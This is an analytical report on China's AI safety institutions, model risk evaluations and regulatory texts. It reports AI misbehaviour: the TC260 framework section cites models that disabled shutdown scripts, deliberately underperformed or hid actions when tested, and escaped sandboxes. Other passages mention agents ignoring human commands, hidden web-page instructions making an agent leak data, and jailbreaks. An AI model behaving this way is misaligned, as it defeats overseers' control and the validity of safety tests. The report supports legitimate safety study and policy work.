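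*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, from six companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The study covered much more of the Chinese industry than the first one, though it left out DeepSeek.

The researchers added 17 scenarios to PACEBench, for a total of 32, and gave more weight to attacks across several machines and less to single flaws and firewalls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 33.5%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 28.0%. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 19.0%. These scores are not directly comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 41.7% in July, because the test had changed. No model completed the full chain of attacks, but the researchers tested only models available by January 2026, so this result may not hold for later ones such as Kimi K3.

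The cyber chapter is also inconsistent. According to the text, every model failed every firewall scenario, but the table of scores shows one success in three for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The overall scores include those successes, so if the text is right, Claude's score should be about 27%. Some of the analysis repeats the July report almost word for word. The work is technically ambitious, but it needed more careful checking before publication.

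Two of the new experiments examine how a model or agent might go wrong after its developer has finished with it. The first concerns *fine-tuning*, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, could make it deceptive on unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues found that dishonesty spread to other subjects even when bad examples made up only 1% to 5% of the training data.

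A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model could cause the problem by accident if its training data contains a few bad examples. Reducing the share of bad examples made the models only slightly more honest, so a developer would apparently have to remove nearly all of the bad examples.

The other experiment tested agents that learn from their own work by storing memories and building tools. An agent may discover that an unsafe shortcut gets good results, remember it and use it again. It may also make a tool with a security hole and keep reusing it. The researchers call this "mis-evolution". They found that both problems persisted at a level too high to dismiss, and that reminding the agent to be safe gave only superficial protection. A test before release can miss this kind of failure because the agent keeps changing after release. The researchers also studied agents on Moltbook, a social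 platform for AI agents, and found that contact with other agents did not seem to make them less safe.

Models that tried to change another model's opinion succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time. Their success rate at changing how another model would vote ranged from 65% for GPT-5.2 to 94% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8. For persuasion of humans, however, the February report summarises the earlier experiment.

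Unlike the first study, this one also proposed remedies. In one, an attacking AI agent looks for vulnerabilities in software and a defending agent repairs them. After five rounds, the defender had fixed 90% of cases without breaking the software, whereas a group of cooperating agents broke it in up to 60% of cases. In another, the researchers trained two small Qwen models to resist persuasion, which cut the average change in their opinions by 62% and 49%. (Calculated from the individual scores, the first figure is closer to 60%.) This training protects AI models from persuasion but does not stop a persuasive model from influencing people.

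The follow-up is more thorough than the July study in most respects, but its new experiments leave out biology and chemistry, the area where the laboratory had been least able to rule out danger and had called for more detailed work. The overview table also no longer has a column of risk zones, so it shows which models scored worse than others but not what the laboratory thinks their developers should do about it.

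### ForesightSafety Bench

Zeng's institute in Beijing took a different approach. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, tried to cover nearly everything that could go wrong with AI, in 94 categories under 20 headings. The headings fall into three groups:

- **Fundamental safety** has seven headings, including privacy, hate speech, sexual content, illegal use and agents that ignore human control.
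- **Extended safety** has five: robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks. The last of these includes loss of control and self-replication.
- **Industrial safety** covers eight fields in which people use AI, such as medicine, finance and government.

The researchers tested 22 models from seven families, including DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen. They measured how often each model responded unsafely, first to ordinary requests and then to five kinds of *jailbreak*, a request worded to get round a model's training. Among the 18 models they ranked, Anthropic's Claude models were safest, and the DeepSeek and GPT models were level with them or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent against jailbreaks.

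DeepSeek's good ranking seems to conflict with the Shanghai results, where DeepSeek-V3 refused only 12.8% of one set of dangerous biology requests. This may be partly because the Beijing institute tested a later version, V3.2. The ranking also covers 20 headings and gives most of its weight to matters other than weapons or loss of control, so a company that has worked hard on hate speech and privacy can rank well overall and still have serious weaknesses in biology safety.

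Apart from the heading on agents, nearly all models did well on fundamental and industrial safety. They did much worse on that heading and on robots, scientific research, social manipulation and existential risks. Tong and colleagues think this is because developers have spent years training models against older and better-defined harms, and because many models have learned to spot forbidden words more than harmful intentions. Some agents pursued a goal so persistently that they ignored commands from humans trying to intervene.

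Models thus do well in the categories covering objectionable content, which Chinese developers already have to test for. But foreign models show a similar pattern, so Chinese rules can't be the only cause.

Jailbreaks changed the models' safety ranking considerably. Some Llama models looked safe when asked directly, but their rate of unsafe answers rose at least several-fold under attack, while Claude's sometimes fell. The researchers also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with V3.2-Speciale, a version DeepSeek had tuned for long reasoning, and found Speciale more vulnerable on several measures. Because the two models share the same basic design, this suggests that training for better reasoning made DeepSeek's model less safe, although one pair of models isn't enough to conclude that every developer would see the same effect.

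The Beijing team criticises earlier tests, including the Shanghai laboratory's, for relying too much on other people's datasets and focusing too little on risks that haven't yet appeared. The first complaint is fair, as the Shanghai biology chapter consists largely of existing public tests. But the Shanghai laboratory at least tried to define what level of danger is unacceptable. A ranking shows only which models did better than others, so even the safest of 18 models could be unsafe.

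### British tools without British access

The Shanghai laboratory ran its hacking puzzles and its biology and chemistry tests in Inspect, free software that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote for testing models. The laboratory also published settings such as the number of attempts. A British evaluator could therefore rerun much of the July study and check the answers, which would allow the two countries to cooperate in a practical way without a treaty.

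The bigger difference is access. The Shanghai researchers could test closed models only after release, through the interfaces that companies offer their customers. The British institute has tested some models before release, by arrangement with the developers, who can still act on a bad result at that point. The Shanghai team also lacked some of the more sensitive private tests, such as one on practical virology.

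Chinese evaluators have the skill to build realistic attack scenarios, run agents through them and look for hidden aims. A lack of expertise in China is therefore unlikely to explain why Chinese developers don't test for severe risks.

### Who has to act on a result

Under the framework, a developer would suspend work on a model in the red zone, but the laboratory's reports can only recommend this. The July study advises developers to add safeguards to models that approach or cross a yellow line, but describes no penalty for ignoring the advice. Other Chinese organizations, including CAICT and Concordia AI, are also producing test results. Concordia AI's separate risk monitor showed multiple models crossing a key threshold in August 2026.

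The advice also came too late for many of the models. Thirteen of the 18 models in the July study were open-weight, as were seven of the 13 in February, so their developers could no longer carry out the "controlled deployment" that the yellow zone calls for.

As the developer of the InternLM models, the Shanghai laboratory could show how a developer applies the zones before release. But it included none of these models in either round, so the studies don't show which zone it would put them in or whether it would hold one back.

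## The institutions and the powers they hold

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the other Chinese institutes that study severe risks can publish warnings about another developer's model, but they have no known legal power to delay its release. Government regulators have that power and have used it mostly to control political content.

| Body | Main work on AI safety | Parent or backer | Power over developers |
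|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Speaks for China in talks with foreign safety institutes | Eight Chinese institutions, with government support | None known |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests models, studies safety, builds its own models | Shanghai city government | None known |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Tests models, classifies risks | Beijing city government | None known |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy research, international dialogue | Tsinghua University | None known |
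| Beijing Academy of AI | Builds and tests models, hosts conferences | Beijing city government and the science ministry | None known |
| CAICT | Tests models, runs the industry alliance AIIA | Industry ministry | None known; companies sign up for its tests |
| Concordia AI | Research, advice, testing, events | Independent social enterprise | None |
| TC260's AI safety working group | Drafts standards | National standards administration | Indirect, when a regulator applies the standards |
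| CAC | Reviews AI services before launch | Central government and Party | Can keep a service from the Chinese public |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls technology exports | Central government | Can require registration of exports; has proposed licences and bans |

### How CnAISDA came about

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. In November 2023 the British government held a summit on severe AI risks at Bletchley Park and, despite controversy, invited China. Britain and the United States announced the first two state AI safety institutes there. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, reports that a small group of Chinese experts with good connections at home and abroad then decided that China should have one too.

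In June 2024, at the Beijing Academy's annual conference, several Chinese panellists told the physicist Max Tegmark that they welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. The Third Plenum's promise of AI oversight a month later encouraged them further. Organisations then began competing for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that described a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute.

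The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and uses the word for "network" rather than "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

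Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has been CnAISDA's main public voice. She presented it in Paris and in a newspaper article as China's equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes, although the website left her out. The other leading figures are Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Yao brings scientific prestige and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms requiring AI to stay under human control. All three work at Tsinghua, and CnAISDA's listed phone number and address are also at the university.

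The founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last is a surprising member because it has little connection to AI. It belongs to the industry ministry and supports more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. It may have been included to provide administrative help or to ensure that someone advocates for development.

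### Why a network

Because CnAISDA is a network, the government did not have to choose among rivals in Beijing and Shanghai, as it would have for a single institute. The network gave all of them a platform and left open who, if anyone, would regulate frontier AI. It also gave China a body that could talk to foreign safety institutes without imposing new duties on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a place in the international discussion, while the experts involved were genuinely worried about catastrophe.

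China built CnAISDA out of existing organisations, but this is weak evidence that it isn't serious, because Canada, France and India built their institutes the same way. CnAISDA's lack of resources is stronger evidence. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that in October 2025, eight months after the launch in Paris, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The lack of a Chinese website also suggests that CnAISDA wasn't intended to supervise Chinese companies.

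CnAISDA has the government's support, though its extent is unclear. Fu said that CnAISDA had this support, and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, later confirmed it in public. Neither statement gave CnAISDA authority over a developer.

### What CnAISDA has done since

Most of CnAISDA's known activity consists of meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned the session about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its other panels that week covered risks from AI agents and technical ways to verify an international agreement. CnAISDA also lent its name to a slightly expanded version of the AIIA's safety commitments.

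A year later CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue on the safety of frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao named misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as risks. He then described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety tests and on automating the evaluation of frontier models.

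The organisers said that CnAISDA would keep advancing research on safety evaluation, but the research presented that evening came from its members at Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. CnAISDA still looks like a place where evaluators meet, and its value depends on what members bring to it and what they do afterwards at their own institutions.

CnAISDA's founding proposals were more ambitious, and included early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks and an international ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The second proposal is hard to combine with the open release of model weights, which Fu defended in the article that introduced CnAISDA. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Since nobody can recall or fix downloaded copies, the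 proposals imply that someone must test an open model before its release and be able to block the release, and CnAISDA can't do either.

### The testers

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is technically the strongest of these institutions. The city government funds it. Its official purpose is to support China's AI industry and produce original research, and safety was added later. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime. Zhou Bowen, who had spent years at IBM, took over after Tang died in late 2023. Besides the risk evaluations described earlier, the laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform with hundreds of tests for language models and models that also handle images.

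CAICT has tested AI products since 2018 and has a closer relationship with industry, because it manages the AIIA. A company that scores well on its tests can show the result to customers, which is probably an important reason companies take part. But companies that expect a bad result can stay away, so the tests are a poor way to learn about the worst models. CAICT has also usually published results without naming the companies, so even a participant that does badly risks little bad publicity.

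CAICT's official list of risks has grown faster than its published testing. In February 2026 it released a new version of its AI Safety Benchmark, with sections on deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The results published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (a model's invented facts) and the security of coding models. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI could not determine when the rest would be tested. The first results of 2026 concerned agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

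The state is preparing more tests of AI models. In July 2026, Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark. The risks it covers include data leaks and hallucinations, which are ordinary commercial problems as well as safety ones.

The Beijing Academy receives money from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It develops large models and runs its own testing platform, FlagEval. In late 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that FlagEval's safety tests covered help with cyberattacks and crime, leaks of private information, and text that "maliciously slanders the CCP", but not a model's ability to escape human control. The Academy has contributed more to AI safety by hosting its annual conference and the scientists' dialogues that produced the red lines.

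In March 2025 the United States put the Academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing still allows some conversations, but researchers who are unsure what is permitted may decide that a joint test isn't worth the cost of legal advice. This is awkward for CnAISDA, because its main job is foreign contact and the Academy is a founding member.

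The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng, serves the capital somewhat as a national safety institute would serve a country. It produced the broad comparison of 22 models described in the previous section and has released a tool for checking the security of AI agents.

### The advisers and the standard-setters

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance advises on Chinese AI rules, studies foreign ones and sends staff to unofficial talks between Chinese and foreign experts. Its influence comes mainly from its leaders' contacts. Xue Lan is its dean and Fu Ying its honorary chair, which helps explain why CnAISDA's address is at the university.

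Concordia AI tracks research, organises forums, advises companies and helped write the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework. It is a small organisation, and in spring 2026 it said that seven new hires would expand its research, events and safety testing. As an outside body, it can publish findings that a company would dislike, but it needs the company's consent to see anything private.

These people's ideas are most likely to become obligations through the standards committee TC260. On March 20, 2026, it announced a separate working group, WG9, to draft AI safety standards. Until then, a group responsible for several emerging technologies, including quantum computing, had handled most of the subject. Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its four vice-chairs. CnAISDA, which can't write rules itself, lists both men among its leaders on its website.

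The other three vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The group's first priorities fit that mixture. TC260 listed these for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of companies' AI security
- the security of services that imitate human interaction
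- the safety of agents
- guardrails for AI systems
- data security and personal information

Work on agents and guardrails could help prevent loss of control. Nothing in the list refers specifically to biological or chemical weapons, despite Zhou's call to anticipate frontier risks.

Standards can also lose their most relevant provisions before they become official. TC260's guidance of February 2024 encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but set no tests for them. The committee dropped that language when it turned the guidance into a draft national standard, which carries more authority. Whether WG9 restores the language and adds a test that a model can fail will be better evidence of the group's importance than its creation was.

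### Engineering in Shanghai, concepts in Beijing

In his part of Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 World AI Conference, argues that China is building a distributed AI safety system in which different institutions specialise. He thinks foreign observers, who for years asked where China's AI safety institute was, may have been asking the wrong question. In his account, Shanghai builds the technical systems for testing models, while Beijing, through Tsinghua and Zeng's institute, works out which risks matter and what the standards should be. He compares this with Chinese policy on semiconductors and quantum technology, where the government also relies on overlapping institutions instead of one independent agency.

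The geographical division is only rough. Triolo counts maturity models, which grade how well an organisation manages safety, among Tsinghua's contributions. But at CnAISDA's event in July 2026, the speaker on the Safety Capability Maturity Model came from the Shanghai laboratory, and Andrew Yao and Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety tests. The Shanghai laboratory also helped write a framework that defines unacceptable outcomes, which is conceptual work. Zeng's institute in Beijing has run a large set of model tests, and CAICT, another large tester, is also in Beijing.

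Triolo's larger claim, that the system is maturing, has better support. Within about a year, the Shanghai laboratory published two rounds of risk evaluations, CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark, and TC260 created WG9.

In early 2026 the spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers or on cloud servers, tested the system in practice. On February 5 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In mid-March the cybersecurity emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the software's mascot. TC260 drafted a guide to safe use, the AIIA tested cloud providers, and CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw along with a patch.

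The response to OpenClaw was quick, and the number of bodies involved seems to have helped. But all of it came after people had begun using the software, and most of it was advice. Responding after release can work for software with a security hole, because users can install the patch, but it would work badly for an open-weight model that could help someone make a pathogen.

Triolo finds little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has legal authority to demand other firms' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval. A thorough evaluator may want earlier versions of a model, records of its internal activity and details of its design. The laboratory can examine much of this after an open-weight model is released, but before release it depends on the developer's willingness to share it.

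That goodwill may be scarce, because the laboratory develops models itself. Triolo points out that building models gives its staff the expertise to evaluate them. But it also gives Alibaba or Zhipu a good reason not to hand over an unreleased model. A separate evaluator with the same skills and no models of its own would be easier to trust, but China doesn't yet have one with the authority to require developers to hand over their models.

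### Who can hold a model back

The CAC must review a generative AI service before a company can offer it to the Chinese public. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concluded that the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model over safety. The 2023 rules on generative AI require safety assessments, but these focus mainly on politically sensitive content.

The review also leaves some models out. The 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering such a service. A company can therefore run a powerful new model internally without review, even though internal use is where an agent could first escape its operators' control. It is less clear whether posting a model's weights for download counts as offering a service.

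Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model and depends on agreements with developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, and the European Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer. Enforcement is due to start in August 2026. Developers don't need approval from the institute or the AI Office to launch a model, so on paper the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has more power over launches.

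In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. They gave the public a month to comment, but required exporters to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the registration requirement as a way to collect data before deciding what to license.

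Some of the proposed export limits cover abilities that safety researchers test for. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at carrying out malicious code, escaping from isolated test environments or copying itself. Models with at least two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, would need a licence. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

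If the ministries adopt the ban, someone will have to measure how well a model can escape or copy itself. The Shanghai laboratory already tests for self-replication, so its results, or similar ones, could for the first time have legal consequences for a developer. But the proposal would exempt technology already in the public domain, and the ministries promised automatic licences and other simple procedures for open-source exports. A company could also keep using a dangerous model in China, because the ban would cover only exports.

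Chinese institutions may gain wider powers over AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports from early November, describes plans for new legislation and for safety standards that would apply from the development stage. The reports gave no timetable, and the standards would still require a body with the right to inspect AI development.

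Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, with members from industry, regulators and the safety field. According to Concordia AI's summary of their paper, they argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or to track where the models spread. They also want closer control over the distribution of the most capable models. Writing before Moonshot released Kimi K3, they did not think that open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly.

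## Party, state and standards documents on AI risk

Whether a Chinese regulator would hold back a model over a severe risk depends a good deal on what official texts require, and these texts differ widely in force. A speech by Xi Jinping can change what ministries work on, but it gives them no rule to enforce against a company. Companies are free to ignore the methods in a voluntary standard. A binding rule can carry penalties, but China's binding AI rules so far deal mostly with other harms.

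| Text | Date | Kind | What developers must do about severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules | 2023 | Binding rule | Pass a safety assessment, mostly of content |
| Third Plenum resolution | July 2024 | Party decision | Nothing directly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Nothing |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Diplomatic plan | Nothing |
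| Emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Nothing |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | 2025 | Law | Nothing new |
| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Binding rule | Put projects before an ethics committee |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Joint policy of three departments | Get better at detecting and stopping agents' misbehaviour |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai | July 2026 | Speech | Nothing directly |
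| Agent safety standard | In drafting, September 2026 | Mandatory standard | Not yet settled |

### From the plenum to Xi's speech

The Third Plenum promised, in one item of a long resolution, to set up oversight systems for AI safety, but it left officials to work out what those systems should do. Senior leaders have since said more about their concerns. Ding Xuexiang, China's top official for science and technology and one of the Party's seven highest leaders, spoke at Davos in January 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, he called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and promised that China would not compete recklessly. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver has to trust before accelerating, and so presented it as a condition for moving fast rather than a reason to slow down.

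In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI, where Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the expert briefing. Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng said that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly on the subject before. The July speech is not a record of the April briefing, so it does not show whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

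The same conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which has 13 proposals for international cooperation. On safety, it proposes:

- tests whose results different countries would recognise
- a global system for sharing information about threats
- more research on interpretability
- ways to trace misuse
- safety guidelines for open-source communities

Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much effect, because it came from the conference rather than the central government, and nobody had publicly named a government body to carry it out. The plan indicates what China is willing to discuss abroad, but it is weaker evidence of what the country will require domestically.

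Xi attended the conference for the first time in July 2026. He called for better measures against loss of control, said AI should "always remain under human control" and told the authorities to watch both its intrinsic and derivative risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Premier Li Qiang had also told the 2025 conference that humanity should always control AI, so the main change was the speaker's rank. This matters because Chinese officials take their priorities from the top leader's words.

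The standards committee's framework also uses "intrinsic" and "derivative" as headings, and it lists AI escaping human control among the derivative risks. In mid-September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun similarly called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China's leaders and diplomats now treat loss of control as a real possibility, but they have not said publicly what test result should stop a release.

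### Three editions of TC260's framework

The most detailed official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has revised every September since 2024. The committee presented the first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), as a way to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second edition has more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, including kill switches and a way to roll a model back to an earlier version.

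The third edition came out on September 14, 2026. TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the CAC, with help from one of the CAC's technical centres, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is therefore a fair guide to how the CAC, the main AI regulator, sees the risks, even though a standards committee publishes it.

**Loss of control.** The first edition treated loss of control as a distant possibility. The second described a sudden "leap" in a model's intelligence, after which the model might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. It also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose".

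In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee brings the problem into the present. It lists misbehaviour by models among their ordinary defects, in the same group as hallucination. A model pursuing a goal may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do, or refuse instructions. The committee then gives cases from industry reports, without naming the developers:

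- Some models, told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better verdict.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

The second case undermines testing, because a developer can't rely on a low score for dangerous capabilities if the model may have deliberately underperformed. The committee acknowledges this by listing the validity of safety tests among the things at stake.

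The preface goes further, describing AI as already showing signs of self-accelerating improvement. It also raises the question of whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. Zheng gave this warning in 2025, and it now appears in an official document.

**Weapons knowledge.** The first two editions mentioned that AI could help malicious people learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The third edition's preface, which sets out what changed over the year, discusses automated hacking, physical harm and self-improving AI but not these weapons. Other official texts also cover the subject unevenly. China's arms-control white paper raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both peaceful and military uses). According to Concordia AI, it did not discuss AI's role in biological or nuclear weapons or in cyberattacks.

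The third edition covers cyberattacks in much more detail. The committee warns that people with little skill can now launch complex attacks by typing instructions in ordinary language. It also describes agents that start attacks on their own while carrying out a legitimate task.

**Open weights.** The framework's second edition called for better security in open-source software and supply chains, after small open models had made powerful AI easier to obtain. The third edition acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. Both criticisms are fair, but the framework does not require stricter tests before an open release.

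The largest change in the third edition concerns agents. It divides agent failures into misuse of the agent's identity or permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the edition's appendix on managing agents to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person must approve dangerous actions, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when it is retired.

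Most of these controls come from ordinary computer security, but they would also help against loss of control. An agent without a password for an outside system, for example, has a harder time getting into it. The controls only restrain the agent from outside, however, so developers still need dangerous-capability tests to learn what the model would attempt if a control failed.

The framework also continues to use *anquan* in a broad sense. The third edition counts export controls that cut off AI supplies as an inherent safety risk, alongside faulty software and vulnerable chips. Its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to have to take sides. The committee calls promoting innovation its "first priority".

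### Why no duty follows

Every edition of the framework is voluntary, but the Carnegie Endowment described the second as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law writes that companies need not follow the third edition, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

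That could give it some practical weight, since a company that needs the CAC's approval has reason to care about the CAC's benchmarks. But turning the framework into obligations is slow. In January 2025 TC260 published a list of standards it planned to write to implement the first edition. Concordia AI noted that by spring 2026 TC260 had not updated the list to match the second edition. A third edition came out that September.

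The grading system also needs more work before anyone can enforce it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second edition introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A powerful model that only its developer's own staff can reach would score low on how widely it is used, however dangerous it was. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones have faults too, but they depend on measured results.

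Officials have been fairly open about gaps in testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails and for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components. In the same report, an official from the cyberspace academy described an existing system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Both may be right if the existing system mainly covers content and conventional security.

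Hu Naying, a safety official at CAICT, the state's main AI testing body, was more specific in October. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), she wrote that China still needed better methods for testing high-risk autonomy, evaluating models during development and monitoring them after deployment. Under particular test conditions, CAICT's own trials had reproduced cases of some frontier models exceeding their permissions and attacking real systems. She cautioned that such incidents don't prove AI is generally out of control, partly because some tests switch off the protections that public products have. But she called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, and for new tests after a major update or a grant of wider permissions, which suggests that developers don't yet do this routinely.

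### Two warnings in September 2026

On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five challenges from AI: built-in technical weaknesses, models that escape control, new threats from agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony". As examples of models escaping control, she cited recent safety tests in which frontier models got out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and into real production systems (Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*). Because she cited actual incidents, her warning is stronger evidence of concern than a scenario about the future would be.

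Her remarks on biology were vaguer. She said AI had made it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to more violations of research ethics. Concordia AI's summary said the regulator had flagged biological risks from AI. That is a reasonable reading, because using AI to engineer a pathogen would violate research ethics. But the term also covers much milder offences, and an official who wanted developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons would need to say so.

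Under "technological hegemony", Wang accused some countries of publishing misleading tests of large models to discredit other nations' technology. Chinese developers could use this official argument to dismiss bad results from foreign institutes.

Less than two weeks later, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published a list of six AI risks. Political security came first, followed by cyberattacks and leaked secrets, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The others were foreign monopolies on technology, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. Loss of control was not among the six headings, although the internet regulator had just given it one. The difference partly reflects the ministry's job, which is to catch spies and protect the Party's rule.

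### What a company must do before launch

Before a company opens a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, it must register the model with the CAC and test the model's answers against the official list of risks. The CAC can refuse to let the service open, but the required tests do not measure how well the model can break into a network, help someone make a pathogen or copy itself to another machine.

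It also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Under Chinese standards, outside safety assessments are optional for developers.

The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the clause is mainly a policy signal. It creates no new duties for developers and doesn't address the use of AI in cyberattacks. It also reflects a broader habit of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

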